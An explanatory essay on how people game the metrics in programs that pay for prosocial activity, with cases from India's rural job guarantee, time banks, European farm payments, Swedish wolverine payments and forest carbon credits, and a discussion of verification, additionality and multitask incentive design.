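# Gaming and verification in programs that pay people for prosocial activity

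## What these programs pay for, and how a record comes apart from the benefit

Governments, charities and mutual-aid groups sometimes reward people for prosocial activity, which is activity intended to benefit other people or the public. Examples include looking after an elderly neighbour, digging a village pond and leaving a forest standing. The reward may be a wage, a cheaper room or a credit exchangeable for someone else's help. These programs come in four main kinds. Workfare schemes pay poor or unemployed people to do public works. Community-service credits reward hours of service with a benefit that an institution controls. Time banks let members earn an hour of help by giving one. Payments for ecosystem services go to landholders who protect or restore nature on their land.

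In each kind of program, the reward depends on a record. The payer seldom sees the activity or its result, and relies on a list of names, a signed timesheet, a photograph or a satellite image. The metric is the recorded quantity that determines payment, such as hours signed for or hectares still forested. The certifier is the person or body who confirms the activity so that it can be paid for, and verification is any check that the recorded activity or result is real. Gaming is raising a metric without a matching rise in the benefit it stands for, whether or not this breaks a rule. Program designers have to decide how much gaming to tolerate and how much to spend on preventing it.

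### Who pays, who receives and who signs

India's rural job guarantee is a very large workfare program. On 1 July 2026, VB-G RAM G replaced the twenty-year-old Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme (MGNREGS) and raised the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of unskilled manual work a year for each rural household that asks for it. The Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025* (2026), a government question-and-answer sheet, sets out the rules. In most states the central government covers 60 percent of the cost and the state covers the rest. Wages go straight to the worker's bank or post office account. Work is counted in person-days, each one worker's attendance for one day, and recorded on an attendance list called the muster roll. Village councils register the households, carry out the works and keep the records. Workers prove attendance through face authentication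 at the worksite, with exceptions for poor network coverage and faulty devices.

The old scheme recorded 2.28 billion person-days in the financial year 2025-26, down from 3.63 billion four years earlier, according to the Ministry of Rural Development's answer to parliament, *Employment Generation Under VB-G RAM G Scheme* (2026). IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026) reports that the new scheme had recorded about 317 million by 24 September, at an average wage of roughly 283 rupees a day. If 1% of those person-days were false, they would have cost about 900 million rupees in twelve weeks.

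Community-service credits tend to be smaller and more local. Beijing Review's *Time Banks for Senior Care* (2019) describes a care home in Hangzhou, in eastern China, that let young people live there for 300 yuan a month (about $43) if they gave the older residents at least 20 hours of service a month, such as smartphone lessons or company in front of the television. The home pays the tenants by forgoing rent, and it is the natural certifier of their hours because its staff and residents are there. Courts and schools that require community service follow much the same pattern, usually with a host charity signing the timesheet.

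Beijing's city government runs a similar program for elderly care, called a time bank. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2023), trained adults earn one coin for each hour of caring for an older person, and can redeem the coins from the age of 60 or give them to older relatives. A saver with 10,000 coins could get a place in a state-run care home. Earning that many would take nearly five years of forty-hour weeks, so an inflated timesheet could be worth a lot.

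In an ordinary time bank, no government or charity backs the credit. A member who drives a neighbour to hospital earns an hour and later spends it on help from another member. The Cambridge Centre for Housing and Planning Research's *Time Bank Evaluation Final Report* traces the idea to the American Edgar Cahn's Time Dollars and dates British schemes from 1998. The giver or the receiver reports the hour, and a local coordinator may enter it. *Year in Review 2025* (2026), from the national charity Timebanking UK, reports 25,723 people, 4,439 organisations and a cumulative total of 6.8 million hours exchanged. Even an honest record like this can mislead. Elsewhere, Timebanking UK presented the same 6.8 million hours as the figure for 2025 alone, which would be about 265 hours per member.

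Governments, water utilities and donors typically fund ecosystem payments. Mexico's national program pays landholders to keep forest standing on the parcels they enrol. The metric is the state of those parcels, which officials or contractors can certify from satellite images and site visits. *Cash for conservation*, a 2026 review by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials of social programs, reports at least 550 programs worldwide, worth over $40 billion. That count dates from 2018, so it is better read as an order of magnitude than as a current figure.

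### Why the payer needs a metric

The payer in a prosocial program usually can't judge the benefit firsthand, as someone buying bread can, because other people receive it. The benefit can also be hard to measure. A hectare of standing forest slows climate change for everybody, but by an amount too small for anyone to notice. A village pond that recharges groundwater is most useful in a dry year, which may come long after the diggers were paid. An afternoon's company for a lonely person has no market price. Because the payer can't wait for such benefits or add them up, it pays for something an official can count soon after the work is done.

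Time banks are a partial exception, because a neighbour who needs a lift knows whether it came. But another member who later honours the driver's credit must rely on the ledger.

Any measure a program can count leaves out part of the benefit. UN Volunteers' *2026年世界志愿服务状况报告* (2025), the UN agency's report on volunteering worldwide, estimates that 2.1 billion people volunteer in a given month, about a third of the working-age population, and finds that direct help to others is more common than work through an organisation. It warns that hours and money values alone miss much of the benefit, such as trust and social ties, and that the design of a measuring tool determines which kinds of volunteering it can detect. A program that pays for signed hours therefore pays nothing for help between neighbours when there is no organisation to sign for it, however valuable that help is.

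Paying for a stand-in then tends to make it less reliable. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Unintended Consequences, *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*). In a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr argued that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, and get the one they reward.

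### Five ways to game a metric

- Fabrication is recording activity that did not happen. In July 2025 India's rural development ministry complained of unrelated photographs that stood in for a day's attendance; its letter is the subject of Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers*.
- Padding starts from real activity and makes it look larger. An Indian official quoted by Kumar (2011), in *Photo evidence mandatory for all NREGA work*, put most reported irregularities down to workers who received wages for "minimal or no work", which takes in padding and fabrication together.
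- Collusion with the certifier turns the check itself into part of the false record. A charity's supervisor might sign for twenty hours after a volunteer has served five, because the volunteer wants the credit and the charity wants the volunteer back.
- Some people collect payment for what would have happened anyway. Costa Rica's national forest program had little effect because deforestation there was already very low, as J-PAL notes; economists discuss this under the name of additionality.
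- Others move their effort from what nobody counts to what the program counts. Some landholders in Mexico, Ecuador and Costa Rica enrolled part of their land, kept the trees on it, and cleared the rest.

Fabrication, padding and collusion leave a false entry in the record, which an inspector with enough time could in principle find. But a Costa Rican landholder who takes money to preserve a forest that nobody meant to cut has told no lie, and an auditor will find the trees the contract requires. A Mexican landholder who keeps the enrolled forest but clears the next field has also kept the contract. More inspection does little in either case, because the problem is what the program chose to pay for and whom it chose to pay. Economists describe the second case formally with the multitask model, in which rewarding one task draws effort away from others.

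Gaming in this sense does not require bad intent. A family that always meant to keep its woodland may enrol in good faith, but the payer still gets no additional benefit for the money.

### Gaming by recipients and gaming in their names

Workers in the Indian scheme do not usually control the record. From January 2023, the Ministry of Rural Development required two time-stamped, geo-tagged photographs of the workers each day on all projects except those for individual beneficiaries, and field staff were responsible for uploading them to the app. When the ministry found misuse in 2025, it asked for disciplinary action against those staff. Down To Earth reported that the ministry also announced that workers would get half a day's wage if only one of the two photographs was on file, and nothing if neither was.

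Discipline falls on the person who falsified or neglected the record, but the wage rule falls on the worker in the photograph, who may have dug all day and has no control over the upload. The rule probably gives workers a reason to press a careless supervisor, but it gives a dishonest one no reason to stop unless that supervisor was taking a share of the wages. Refusing or cutting off someone who did the work is wrongful exclusion, and docking workers' pay for an official's fraud can easily cause it.

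When recipients do the gaming, the payer's main remedy is to change the terms it offers them. A forest program can require landholders to enrol all their land. A service-credit program can ask the person who received the help to confirm the hours, or keep the reward too small to make a false timesheet worthwhile. Penalties also make sense, because they fall on the person who chose to cheat.

Gaming by officials and other intermediaries calls for measures that remove their control over the record or the money. India's new law bars contractors from the works and sends wages directly to workers' accounts, so an official who invents a worker must also control a bank account or collude with someone who has one. Councils must display muster rolls and payments in public every week, so villagers can see if a neighbour is listed for work that the neighbour never did. The law also raises the limit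 on administrative spending from 6 to 9 percent, partly to train and pay field staff, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat* (2026).

The two groups are sometimes hard to separate. A worker may lend an official their name and bank account in return for part of the wage. Direct payment then offers no protection, because the account holder is complicit. Asking who gained from a false entry is still the right place to start, since the name on the muster roll is not enough to identify who did.

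### What detected fraud can and cannot show

Evidence about gaming comes mainly from audits, prosecutions, comparisons of records with surveys, and randomized trials. They catch different things.

An audit compares a record with whatever remains of the activity, such as a pond, a witness or a second set of papers. In India's social audits, the village assembly checks the records of workers and public works with help from a state audit unit. Prosecutions cover a much narrower set of cases, because a prosecutor needs proof against a named person, often years after the event. The number of convictions depends on the capacity of police and courts as well as on the amount of fraud.

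Surveys can reveal fraud that nobody has caught. Investigators ask a sample of households how many days they worked and how much money they received, then compare the answers with the official record. The difference is an estimate of leakage, the money recorded as wages that workers never receive. The estimate is rough because people forget days they worked, and a worker who shared in the proceeds of a false entry has good reason to confirm it.

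Randomized trials assign a payment or a checking rule at random and compare outcomes between the groups. They can expose gaming that breaks no rule, because researchers can measure the benefit directly, including the part the program does not count. In a Mexican pilot trial that J-PAL describes, researchers found heavy clearing on land that participants had left out of their contracts when participants could choose which parcels to enrol. An audit of the enrolled parcels would have missed this clearing. Researchers can rarely tell from a trial which landholders cleared land because of the payment.

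Newspapers and ministries usually report detected fraud, which is a poor estimate of total fraud because it depends on how many places auditors visit and how much they notice there. Bhanote (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, reports that by December 2025 only 63 percent of India's roughly 270,000 village councils had held any social audit in the financial year. The councils are also short of staff, with one secretary looking after 17 councils on average.

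A hypothetical example shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose that 10 percent of person-days are false everywhere, auditors reach 63 percent of councils, and they spot one in three of the false entries there. They will detect false entries amounting to about 2 percent of all person-days, a fifth of the true rate. If auditors reached every council and still spotted one in three, detected fraud would rise by more than half even if nobody behaved differently. If the extra audits also deterred some cheats and cut the true rate to 8 percent, the detected rate would still rise to about 2.7 percent, so the published figures would get worse even though fraud had fallen.

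A count of flagged entries can also overstate fraud. The Indian ministry's 2025 list of misuse included failure to upload the afternoon photograph. Some supervisors surely skipped it to hide an empty worksite, but the new law has an exception for places with poor or no network, which implies that an honest crew can fail to produce the required record. The count may therefore be too high in villages with bad reception. It may still understate fraud where supervisors have learned to upload the previous day's photograph on time.

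## Choosing what to count: hours, actions or results

The designer of a program should choose what to pay for before deciding how to check it, because inspection does little good if the program counts the wrong thing. A government that wants more wild flowers in hay meadows, for example, can pay farmers for hours of conservation work, for an action such as leaving the grass uncut until mid-June, or for a result such as the number of plant species an expert finds in the field.

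| Unit | What the payer has to observe | Risk to the participant | Usual gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Someone present and working, for the whole period | Low: the pay is the same if the work fails | Padding, slow work, signatures for absent people |
| Actions | The finished task or its traces | Fairly low: the task may cost more than expected | Doing the task where it is easiest or least useful |
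| Results | The outcome itself, often with an expert and in one season | High: weather, neighbours and the starting condition all matter | Manufacturing the thing counted, or enrolling what already qualifies |

Counting hours suits work whose value comes partly from someone being there, such as sitting with a sick person. It works poorly for piecework, because a slow worker earns more than a quick one for the same job. Time banks accept this and credit every hour equally.

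Actions are usually cheaper to check than results. Wuepper and Huber (2022) point out in *Comparing effectiveness and return on investment of action- and results-based agri-environmental payments* that farmers also tend to think paying for actions is fairer, since everyone gets the same money for the same practice. But the payer bears the risk that the practice does nothing on a particular field. Payment for results moves that risk to the farmer, who can lose money because of a dry spring after doing everything right, but it also lets the farmer use local knowledge about what works. That freedom is most valuable where the link between practice and outcome is uncertain and the farmer understands it better than the payer does.

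### When the counted task competes with an uncounted one

An accurate metric can still do harm, because people have limited time and the program counts only part of what they do with it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how much to pay for one task when a second task matters but nobody can measure it. Its example is a teacher whose pupils' test scores measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. The same reasoning applies to a volunteer who earns a credit for each meal delivered to a housebound person but nothing for staying to talk.

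The volunteer chooses how much effort to put into each task. Effort places a burden, C, on the volunteer in time and tiredness, and produces a benefit, B, that the payer cares about. The payer observes delivery effort with some error and offers a fixed sum plus a rate, a, for each recorded unit.

The volunteer keeps delivering until the burden of a little more effort equals *a*, the credit that effort earns. Talking earns nothing, so the volunteer talks only until a little more would become a burden. The argument depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do some useful work without being paid. If volunteers never talked unpaid, there would be no conversation for the delivery credit to displace.

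The payer then looks for the rate that gives the largest benefit after subtracting the volunteer's costs. Those costs include the worry of a payment that varies with measurement error. The fixed sum drops out, because it only moves money between the two sides. If both kinds of effort stay above zero, the best rate is:

a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + r × s × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂))

- B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on the counted task and on the uncounted task.
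- C₁₁ is the rate at which the cost of an extra unit of counted effort climbs as the volunteer does more of it. C₂₂ is the same for uncounted effort.
- C₁₂ is the amount by which more effort on one task raises the cost of an extra unit on the other. It is positive when the tasks compete, zero when they are independent and negative when doing one makes the other easier.
- r is the volunteer's aversion to risk.
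- s is the variance of the error in measuring the counted task.

The numerator is the net benefit of one more unit of counted effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of uncounted effort the participant gives up to supply that unit, and B₂ is the value of each unit of uncounted effort. The denominator lowers the pay rate further when measurement is noisy, when the participant dislikes risk, or when effort responds only weakly to pay.

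Suppose B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and r × s all equal 1. If the tasks are independent, C₁₂ is 0 and the best rate is 0.5. If they compete and C₁₂ is 0.5, the numerator falls to 0.5 and the denominator to 1.75, so the best rate is about 0.29. Each extra delivery now reduces conversation by half a unit, and the payer should pay only for the value left after that loss.

If the values above stay constant as effort changes, a payer who ignores the competition and sets the delivery credit at 0.50 gets less than half of the gain available at 0.29. With a credit above about 0.57, the program does worse than it would with a flat payment alone.

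Better measurement of deliveries doesn't solve the problem. Even with no measurement error, competition between the tasks would halve the best rate from 1 to 0.5. If conversation were worth twice as much as delivery (B₂ = 2), the best rate with competing tasks would be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a home-repair contractor whose time is fully interchangeable between speed, which the customer can measure, and care, which the customer can't. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

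But tasks don't always compete. A delivery brings the volunteer to the door, which may make conversation easier. With C₁₂ at −0.5, the best rate rises to about 0.86. A designer has to find out which case applies, and watching a few rounds of deliveries would probably show this better than theory would.

When tasks do compete for effort, a low rate is only one remedy. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can do better by putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and paying strong incentives only for the first. A meals charity could pay drivers per delivery and give companions a flat stipend. But the stipend relies on companions who care about the visit, since those who don't will sign in and then ignore the client.

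### Paying farmers for actions and for results

Farm conservation has the best evidence on whether to pay for actions or results, because governments have used both on similar land. The Burren Programme, which ran in a limestone district in the west of Ireland, split its money roughly equally between the two. According to the program's *Our approach*, farmers proposed jobs such as clearing scrub or mending walls, paid part of the cost, and received the rest when the job was complete and up to standard. These payments did not depend on how the plants responded.

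The results payment depended on a yearly score from 0 to 10 for each field. A farm advisor scored the field using a checklist of nine weighted criteria, including grazing level, bare soil, encroaching scrub and damage around feeding sites. Farmers could appeal, the program's staff reviewed every score, and government inspectors checked many of them. Fields scoring 6 or more earned €8 to €180 a hectare, at a rate that rose with the score and also depended on the size of the farm. The average results payment in 2019 was €2,576 per farmer.

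On 147 farms that took part throughout, the average score rose from 6.61 in 2010 to 7.43 in 2019. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the program gives no scores for comparable farms outside it, and farms that stayed for a decade may be the keener ones. The score also determined payment, so some of the rise could come from farmers and advisors learning the checklist.

Scoring fields takes a lot of work, which grows with the program. Ireland has since moved the Burren into ACRES, a national scheme. The Burren Programme had just over 300 farmers and 11,000 assessed hectares, while ACRES had more than 1,000 farmers and an expected 40,000 hectares in the Burren and Aran area, according to official figures in the records of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2023). Nationally, advisors and farmers returned 115,990 scorecards for 2025, according to Agriland's *Almost 116,000 ACRES scorecards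 submitted to DAFM*. A small team that knows every farm can review every score, but 116,000 scorecards are probably too many to review with the same care.

ACRES also shows the risk to participants. Farmers on Achill, an island off the west coast, complained that scoring had sharply reduced the payments they expected (*ACRES failing Achill's commonage farmers say scheme participants*, Irish Farmers Journal). The low scores may be accurate, but a farmer who shares a hillside can't do much about its condition alone, and a payment that depends on things farmers can't change mostly adds worry.

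Switzerland allows a better comparison, because a 2014 reform raised some payments and left others unchanged. A farmer earns an action payment for a hay meadow that gets no fertiliser and stays uncut until 15 June. The farmer can then ask for a botanical visit, and also earns a results payment if the expert finds at least six species from a regional list. The expert follows a protocol that sets where to start searching and how to treat the edges, and inspectors must return at least every four years.

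Wuepper and Huber used census data on all Swiss farms from 2010 to 2017 to compare farms whose payments rose with similar farms whose payments did not. A 1 percent rise in the action payment increased the enrolled area by about 0.6 percent, while the same rise in the results payment increased it by about 1 percent. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the two may be equally effective at enrolling land.

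An additional hectare costs the government less when it pays for results than when it pays for actions. Dividing the paper's estimates of the extra payments per farm (1,113 francs for actions and 613 for results) by the hectares each farm added gives about 2,300 francs per additional hectare for actions and 1,500 for results. The paper reports the opposite order, 713 francs for actions and 1,102 for results, because it divides the rise in the rate per hectare by the added hectares. That leaves out the higher rate the government also has to pay on land already in the scheme.

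Wuepper and Huber estimate that each extra franc bought 1.0 franc of public benefit through the action payment and 3.6 francs through the results payment. Most of this gap arises because they value a species-rich hectare at 5,580 francs and one that merely follows the rules at 2,342. They derived those values from 79 European studies of what people would pay for grassland. People offered more for the same change in farming when the survey described it as protecting biodiversity than when it was described as maintaining the landscape. If this difference in survey wording is a poor proxy for the difference between meadows, the threefold advantage is a guess, though its direction is plausible.

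Area is also only a proxy, because a higher payment might persuade farmers to request a visit for meadows that were already full of flowers. Schaub, Roth and Bonev (2025) avoided this problem in *The effect of result‐based agri‐environmental payments on biodiversity* by using 20 years of plant surveys from randomly selected Swiss plots, which botanists had carried out whether or not the farmer wanted payment. After the reform, plant diversity rose on plots that had fallen just short of the six-species threshold, but not on plots that already met it. Plots far below the threshold responded less than those just below it, according to Agrarforschung Schweiz's *Result-based Agri-environmental Payments*.

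So the payment did produce flowers, but mainly where one or two more species would earn the money. A farmer with six species earns nothing more for a seventh, and a farmer with one species faces years of work before any payment. Adding more thresholds should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Biodiversity and the design of result-based payments* (Schaub, Pfaff and Bonev, 2025) studied a pilot in Lower Saxony, in northern Germany, that replaced a single plant threshold with several. Bird diversity rose compared with the single-threshold scheme. The farmers weren't paid for birds, so this makes it more likely that the plant count reflected a wider benefit.

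### Paying herders for live predators

Sweden's carnivore payments used a results metric that worked well for years and then ran into trouble. The Sámi, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, herd reindeer across land where wolverines and lynx hunt them. Until 1996, herders had to find the carcass of a reindeer killed by a predator to get compensation. Zabel, Bostedt and Engel (2013), in *Performance Payments for Groups*, explain that searching was cumbersome and that the money gave herders no direct reason to leave predators alive.

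The state now pays for the predators' offspring instead. Herders and rangers search together for dens and cubs in late winter, and since 2002 the state has paid 200,000 kronor, or about $30,000 at 2013 exchange rates, for each documented wolverine litter. The money goes to the herding community, known as a Sámi village, because a wolverine roams too widely to be credited to one herder. Each village decides how to use it. The payment does not depend on how many reindeer die, so a herder who protects the herd well keeps the whole benefit.

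Registered wolverine litters rose from 57 in 2002 to 125 in 2012. To find out whether the payment contributed, Persson, Rauset and Chapron (2015), in *Paying for an Endangered Predator Leads to Population Recovery*, followed 95 adult wolverines with radio transmitters. Poachers killed about 8 percent of the females and 21 percent of the males each year. One would expect this pattern if the money mattered, since it is paid only for breeding females. Males made up half of the 709 wolverines killed legally in Norway, so they do not seem to be easier targets. In the researchers' model, the population grew by 6 percent a year at the observed killing rates, but shrank by 3 percent a year if poachers killed females as often as males.

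The study has no good data from before 1996, and it can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the monitoring. Rangers and herders spent each spring around the dens, where poachers used to dig out females with cubs at that time of year. Nobody has reported an attempt at a den since the scheme began. Some of the protection may therefore have come from the checking, and a cheaper method that didn't send rangers and herders to the dens might lose that protection.

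Pettersson, Persson and Aronsson (2026), in *The Paradox of Success in Conservation Performance Payments*, returned to Norrbotten, Sweden's northernmost county, with nearly three decades of records and new interviews. They found that the wolverine recovery there had reversed and that herders no longer trusted the scheme. The payment stayed at 200,000 kronor for two decades and then rose by only 25,000, although the law calls for yearly adjustment. Its real value has roughly halved, according to *Crisis for Sweden’s celebrated model for coexistence between carnivores and reindeer herders* (2026), a summary from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences. Herders' costs also grew as the program succeeded, because more wolverines meant more dead reindeer.

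The count has become less reliable because mild winters and poor snow make tracks and dens harder to find. Herders can therefore lose payment for litters that exist. The researchers believe that some of the recorded decline is real, but nobody knows how much. Sweden is moving to DNA from droppings and urine, which depends less on snow but identifies individual animals instead of litters. The state would then be paying for individuals, with a male counting as much as a breeding female, and Persson warns that protection of females and cubs may weaken.

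### Hanoi's rat tails

People can sometimes manufacture a result that is easy to count. Historian Michael Vann's *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003) reconstructs the standard example from French colonial archives. In 1902, rats were thriving in Hanoi's new sewers, and the French administration feared plague. It first hired rat catchers, who at their peak killed more than 20,000 rats in a day. It then offered the public one cent a rat and asked for only the tail as proof, so that officials wouldn't have to handle the carcasses.

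Officials soon noticed live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go, presumably so they would breed. Others brought rats in from outside the city, and inspectors found people farming them on the outskirts. The administration abandoned the bounty.

Requiring whole carcasses would have stopped people from cutting the tails off live rats, but not from farming rats. The French wanted fewer living rats but paid for dead ones, which people could supply by raising more. By contrast, a Swedish herder who increased the number of wolverines breeding in the wild would be producing the result the state wanted.

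In a better-known story, British officials in Delhi paid for dead cobras until residents began to breed them. It makes the same point but seems to have less archival evidence, so Hanoi is the safer case to cite.

### Questions to answer before fixing the unit

- If someone found a cheap way to produce the thing counted, would the payer be pleased? If not, expect somebody to look for one.
- What useful things do participants already do unpaid, and would the counted task take time from them? If so, pay less for the counted task or give it to different people.
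- How much of the result can one participant control within a payment period? Where the answer is "not much", pay at least part of the money for actions, or pay a group that controls more of it.
- Who sits just below each payment threshold, and who sits far below or already above it? A single threshold mostly motivates the people just below.
- Can the payer still afford the same checks with ten times as many participants? If not, a cruder metric from the start may be better than a good one that inspectors stop applying properly.
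- Will a change in weather, technology or staff alter the count when the benefit has not changed? Running the old and new methods side by side for a few seasons would show how far they differ.
- If the program works, who pays for the success? A payment per litter, hectare or visit needs a budget that can grow, and a rate that keeps up with participants' costs.

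## Paying for what would have happened anyway

A forest program gains nothing by paying an honest landowner who never meant to clear the trees. The payment has zero additionality, which is the part of a paid-for activity or result that would not have occurred without the payment. To measure additionality, the payer needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the program. An inspector can count the standing trees, but nobody can observe how many would be standing without the offer.

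Suppose a government pays landowners $50 per parcel to keep 100 parcels of forest standing for a year. At the end of the year all 100 are intact, so an auditor reports full compliance at $50 a parcel. But the owners of 90 parcels never meant to clear them. The government spent $5,000 to save 10 parcels, or $500 each. Economists call the $4,500 that went to the other owners inframarginal payments, meaning payments for behaviour that the money did not change.

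Paying more doesn't necessarily help. A rate of $80 might persuade five more owners to enrol parcels they would otherwise have cleared, but the government would then owe $80 on all 105 parcels. It would spend $8,400 to save 15 parcels, or $560 each. Voluntary enrolment also appeals most to owners with no other plans for their land, because they give up nothing by joining, so a program with a limited budget may fill up with the people it affects least.

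### Taking away the choice of parcels

Mexico's national program lets owners choose which parcels to enrol. Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra (2024), in *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness*, give the example of an owner with 20 hectares of forest who wants to clear four. She enrols the other 16, collects payment for them and clears the four as planned. If the program required her to enrol all 20, she would have to spare the four or go without the money.

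In the model, b is the landowner's benefit from clearing a hectare, d is the cost of clearing it, and p is the payment for leaving it uncleared. With no program, she clears every hectare where b is greater than d. If she can choose which hectares to enrol, she enrols every hectare where b is less than d + p, so the program saves only those where b lies between d and d + p. Under the all-or-nothing contract, she complies if the payment on her whole forest exceeds the total profit she gives up by not clearing.

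Suppose the payment is $50 a hectare and the four hectares would earn her $20, $80, $120 and $160 after the cost of clearing. With a free choice she enrols 17 hectares, and the program saves one hectare for $850. Under the all-or-nothing contract she receives $1,000 and gives up $380, so she accepts, and the program saves four hectares at $250 each. The payment for her safe land now helps persuade her to spare the rest. But if the four hectares together would earn her more than $1,000, she clears them and the program saves nothing. The all-or-nothing contract should therefore get fewer people to comply but save more forest per person who does, and theory alone can't settle which effect is larger.

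The researchers tested this in five communities in Marqués de Comillas, a cattle-ranching frontier in the rainforest of Chiapas, southern Mexico. They recruited 64 landholders whom the national program had turned down in 2021 because it had run out of money. Each application listed the parcels the owner wanted to enrol, so the researchers knew which land people in both groups would have chosen. On average, the owners had left 49 percent of their forest out of their applications.

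Survey staff mapped the plots by walking them with GPS. A random draw within each community then gave 33 owners a contract for the parcels in their application and 31 owners a contract for all their forest. Both contracts paid 1,000 pesos (about $50) a hectare after one year, but only to owners who had cleared no enrolled land. The researchers measured clearing from satellite images with pixels less than five metres across.

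Owners with the ordinary contract cleared 14.2 percent of their forest during the study. Owners who had to enrol everything cleared 5.7 percentage points less, a reduction of 41 percent. The whole difference came from land that owners had wanted to leave out, where the ordinary group cleared 28.8 percent and the full-enrolment group cleared 13.5 points less. On the parcels that owners had chosen to enrol, the ordinary group cleared only 1.9 percent and the full-enrolment group about the same, so owners had evidently known which land was at little risk of being cleared.

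As the model predicted, fewer people complied with the stricter contract (22 of 31) than with the other (30 of 33). Most of the nine who did not comply had signed up and then cleared some of their forest, so they received nothing for the parts they had kept.

The estimate of cost-effectiveness is less secure than the 41 percent. Every participant was offered payment, so the trial couldn't measure how much forest either contract saved compared with no program. The researchers instead used an earlier study in the region, which implied that ordinary contracts reduce clearing by 2.2 percentage points a year on enrolled land. On that assumption, the ordinary contract saved 7.3 hectares at $2,143 each and the full-enrolment contract saved 65.8 hectares at $448 each, making the full-enrolment contract 4.8 times as cost-effective. If ordinary contracts actually save twice as much as the earlier study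 found, that ratio falls to about 2.8, which would still be a large gain from changing one clause.

The two groups also differed at the start. In the year before the trial, owners in the ordinary group had cleared 28 percent of the land they later left out, compared with 19 percent in the other group. Adjusting for this lowers the effect from 5.7 points to 4.9. When the researchers gave equal weight to each owner instead of each pixel, the effect was 3.9 points and they could not distinguish it from zero, because the gains came from owners with a lot of forest. An earlier draft by Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues used 63 of the 64 owners and put the same figure at 2.5 points, so a single owner can change the estimate considerably in a sample this small.

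The contract would also be harder to run in a national program. Mexico's usual contracts last five years, and an owner who will leave a whole forest alone for one year may not do so for five. The government signs most contracts with communities, doesn't map every holding, and often makes partial payments to people who break the terms. Still, a Ugandan program that also required full enrolment did well compared with a group that received no payment, so the evidence for this requirement doesn't come only from these 64 people.

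### How a seller can raise a baseline

Mexico pays a flat rate per hectare, so the baseline affects only the evaluation of the program, whereas in carbon markets the baseline determines the payment. A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it, and companies buy credits to offset their emissions. Forest projects under REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) earn credits for the difference between forecast and actual clearing.

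If a forest would lose 100 hectares without a project and loses 80 with it, the project saves 20 hectares. But if the developer forecast a loss of 300 hectares without the project, it can sell credits for 220 hectares, 11 times the true saving. A better satellite would measure the 80 hectares more precisely but would not correct the forecast.

Under the first generation of rules, developers drew up these forecasts themselves, usually from past clearing in a reference area. They could choose a reference area that was more exposed to farmers and loggers than the project forest. *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* (2024), by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, likens this to gerrymandering. Developers could also extrapolate from a period of unusually heavy clearing. The forecast then typically stayed fixed for ten years, even if the pressure on the forest fell.

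In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) tested such forecasts for 27 projects in six countries. For each project site, they combined unprotected areas with a similar history of clearing and used later clearing in those areas as the baseline, a technique called synthetic control. Only 6 of the 26 sites they could analyse showed some evidence of reduced clearing. Eighteen projects had published enough data to compare credits. Their developers had forecast up to 89 million by 2020, and West and colleagues estimated that 5.5 million of these, about 6 percent, reflected real reductions.

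The researchers offer three explanations: developers forecast badly, the fixed baselines went out of date, or developers inflated the baselines to sell more credits. All three produce the same excess, so it is impossible to tell from its size whether anyone meant to cheat.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the paper by West and colleagues to be retracted or heavily revised. One of the critics sat on an advisory group at Verra, the organisation that certified the projects. They objected to the comparison areas. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, three of the four areas were in savanna, and by their tests, 24 of 30 sites had no valid comparison. They also argued that the satellite data missed clearing, which could hide 89 percent of a project's benefit in dry African woodland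 and 17 percent in wet tropical forest. They pointed out that West and colleagues had counted the credits developers forecast, although Verra had issued only 65 million.

The complaint about comparison areas is serious and casts doubt on the verdict for any single project. The calculation errors matter less. By Mitchard and colleagues' own estimate, correcting them raises the share of real credits from about 6 percent to about 10 percent. Adding their wet-forest correction for the satellite data would raise it to roughly 12 percent.

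Later work supports the charge of over-crediting but gives a more favorable picture of the projects. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Four in five projects had reduced clearing, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, but the projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided clearing as the evaluations supported. Nine projects accounted for much of the excess. Swinfield and colleagues traced the excess to the choice of control areas and models. They found that the choice of forest map did not explain it, which answers part of Mitchard's objection.

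West is one of Swinfield's co-authors, so this check is not wholly independent. Several of the same researchers also wrote *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026), which, as its title indicates, rejects the idea that hidden differences between forests produced the result. A separate team reached a similar view in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. Down To Earth reported in *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* that only 19 percent of the projects met their reported targets. Many of the others achieved something, according to iDiv, the German biodiversity centre where one of the team works.

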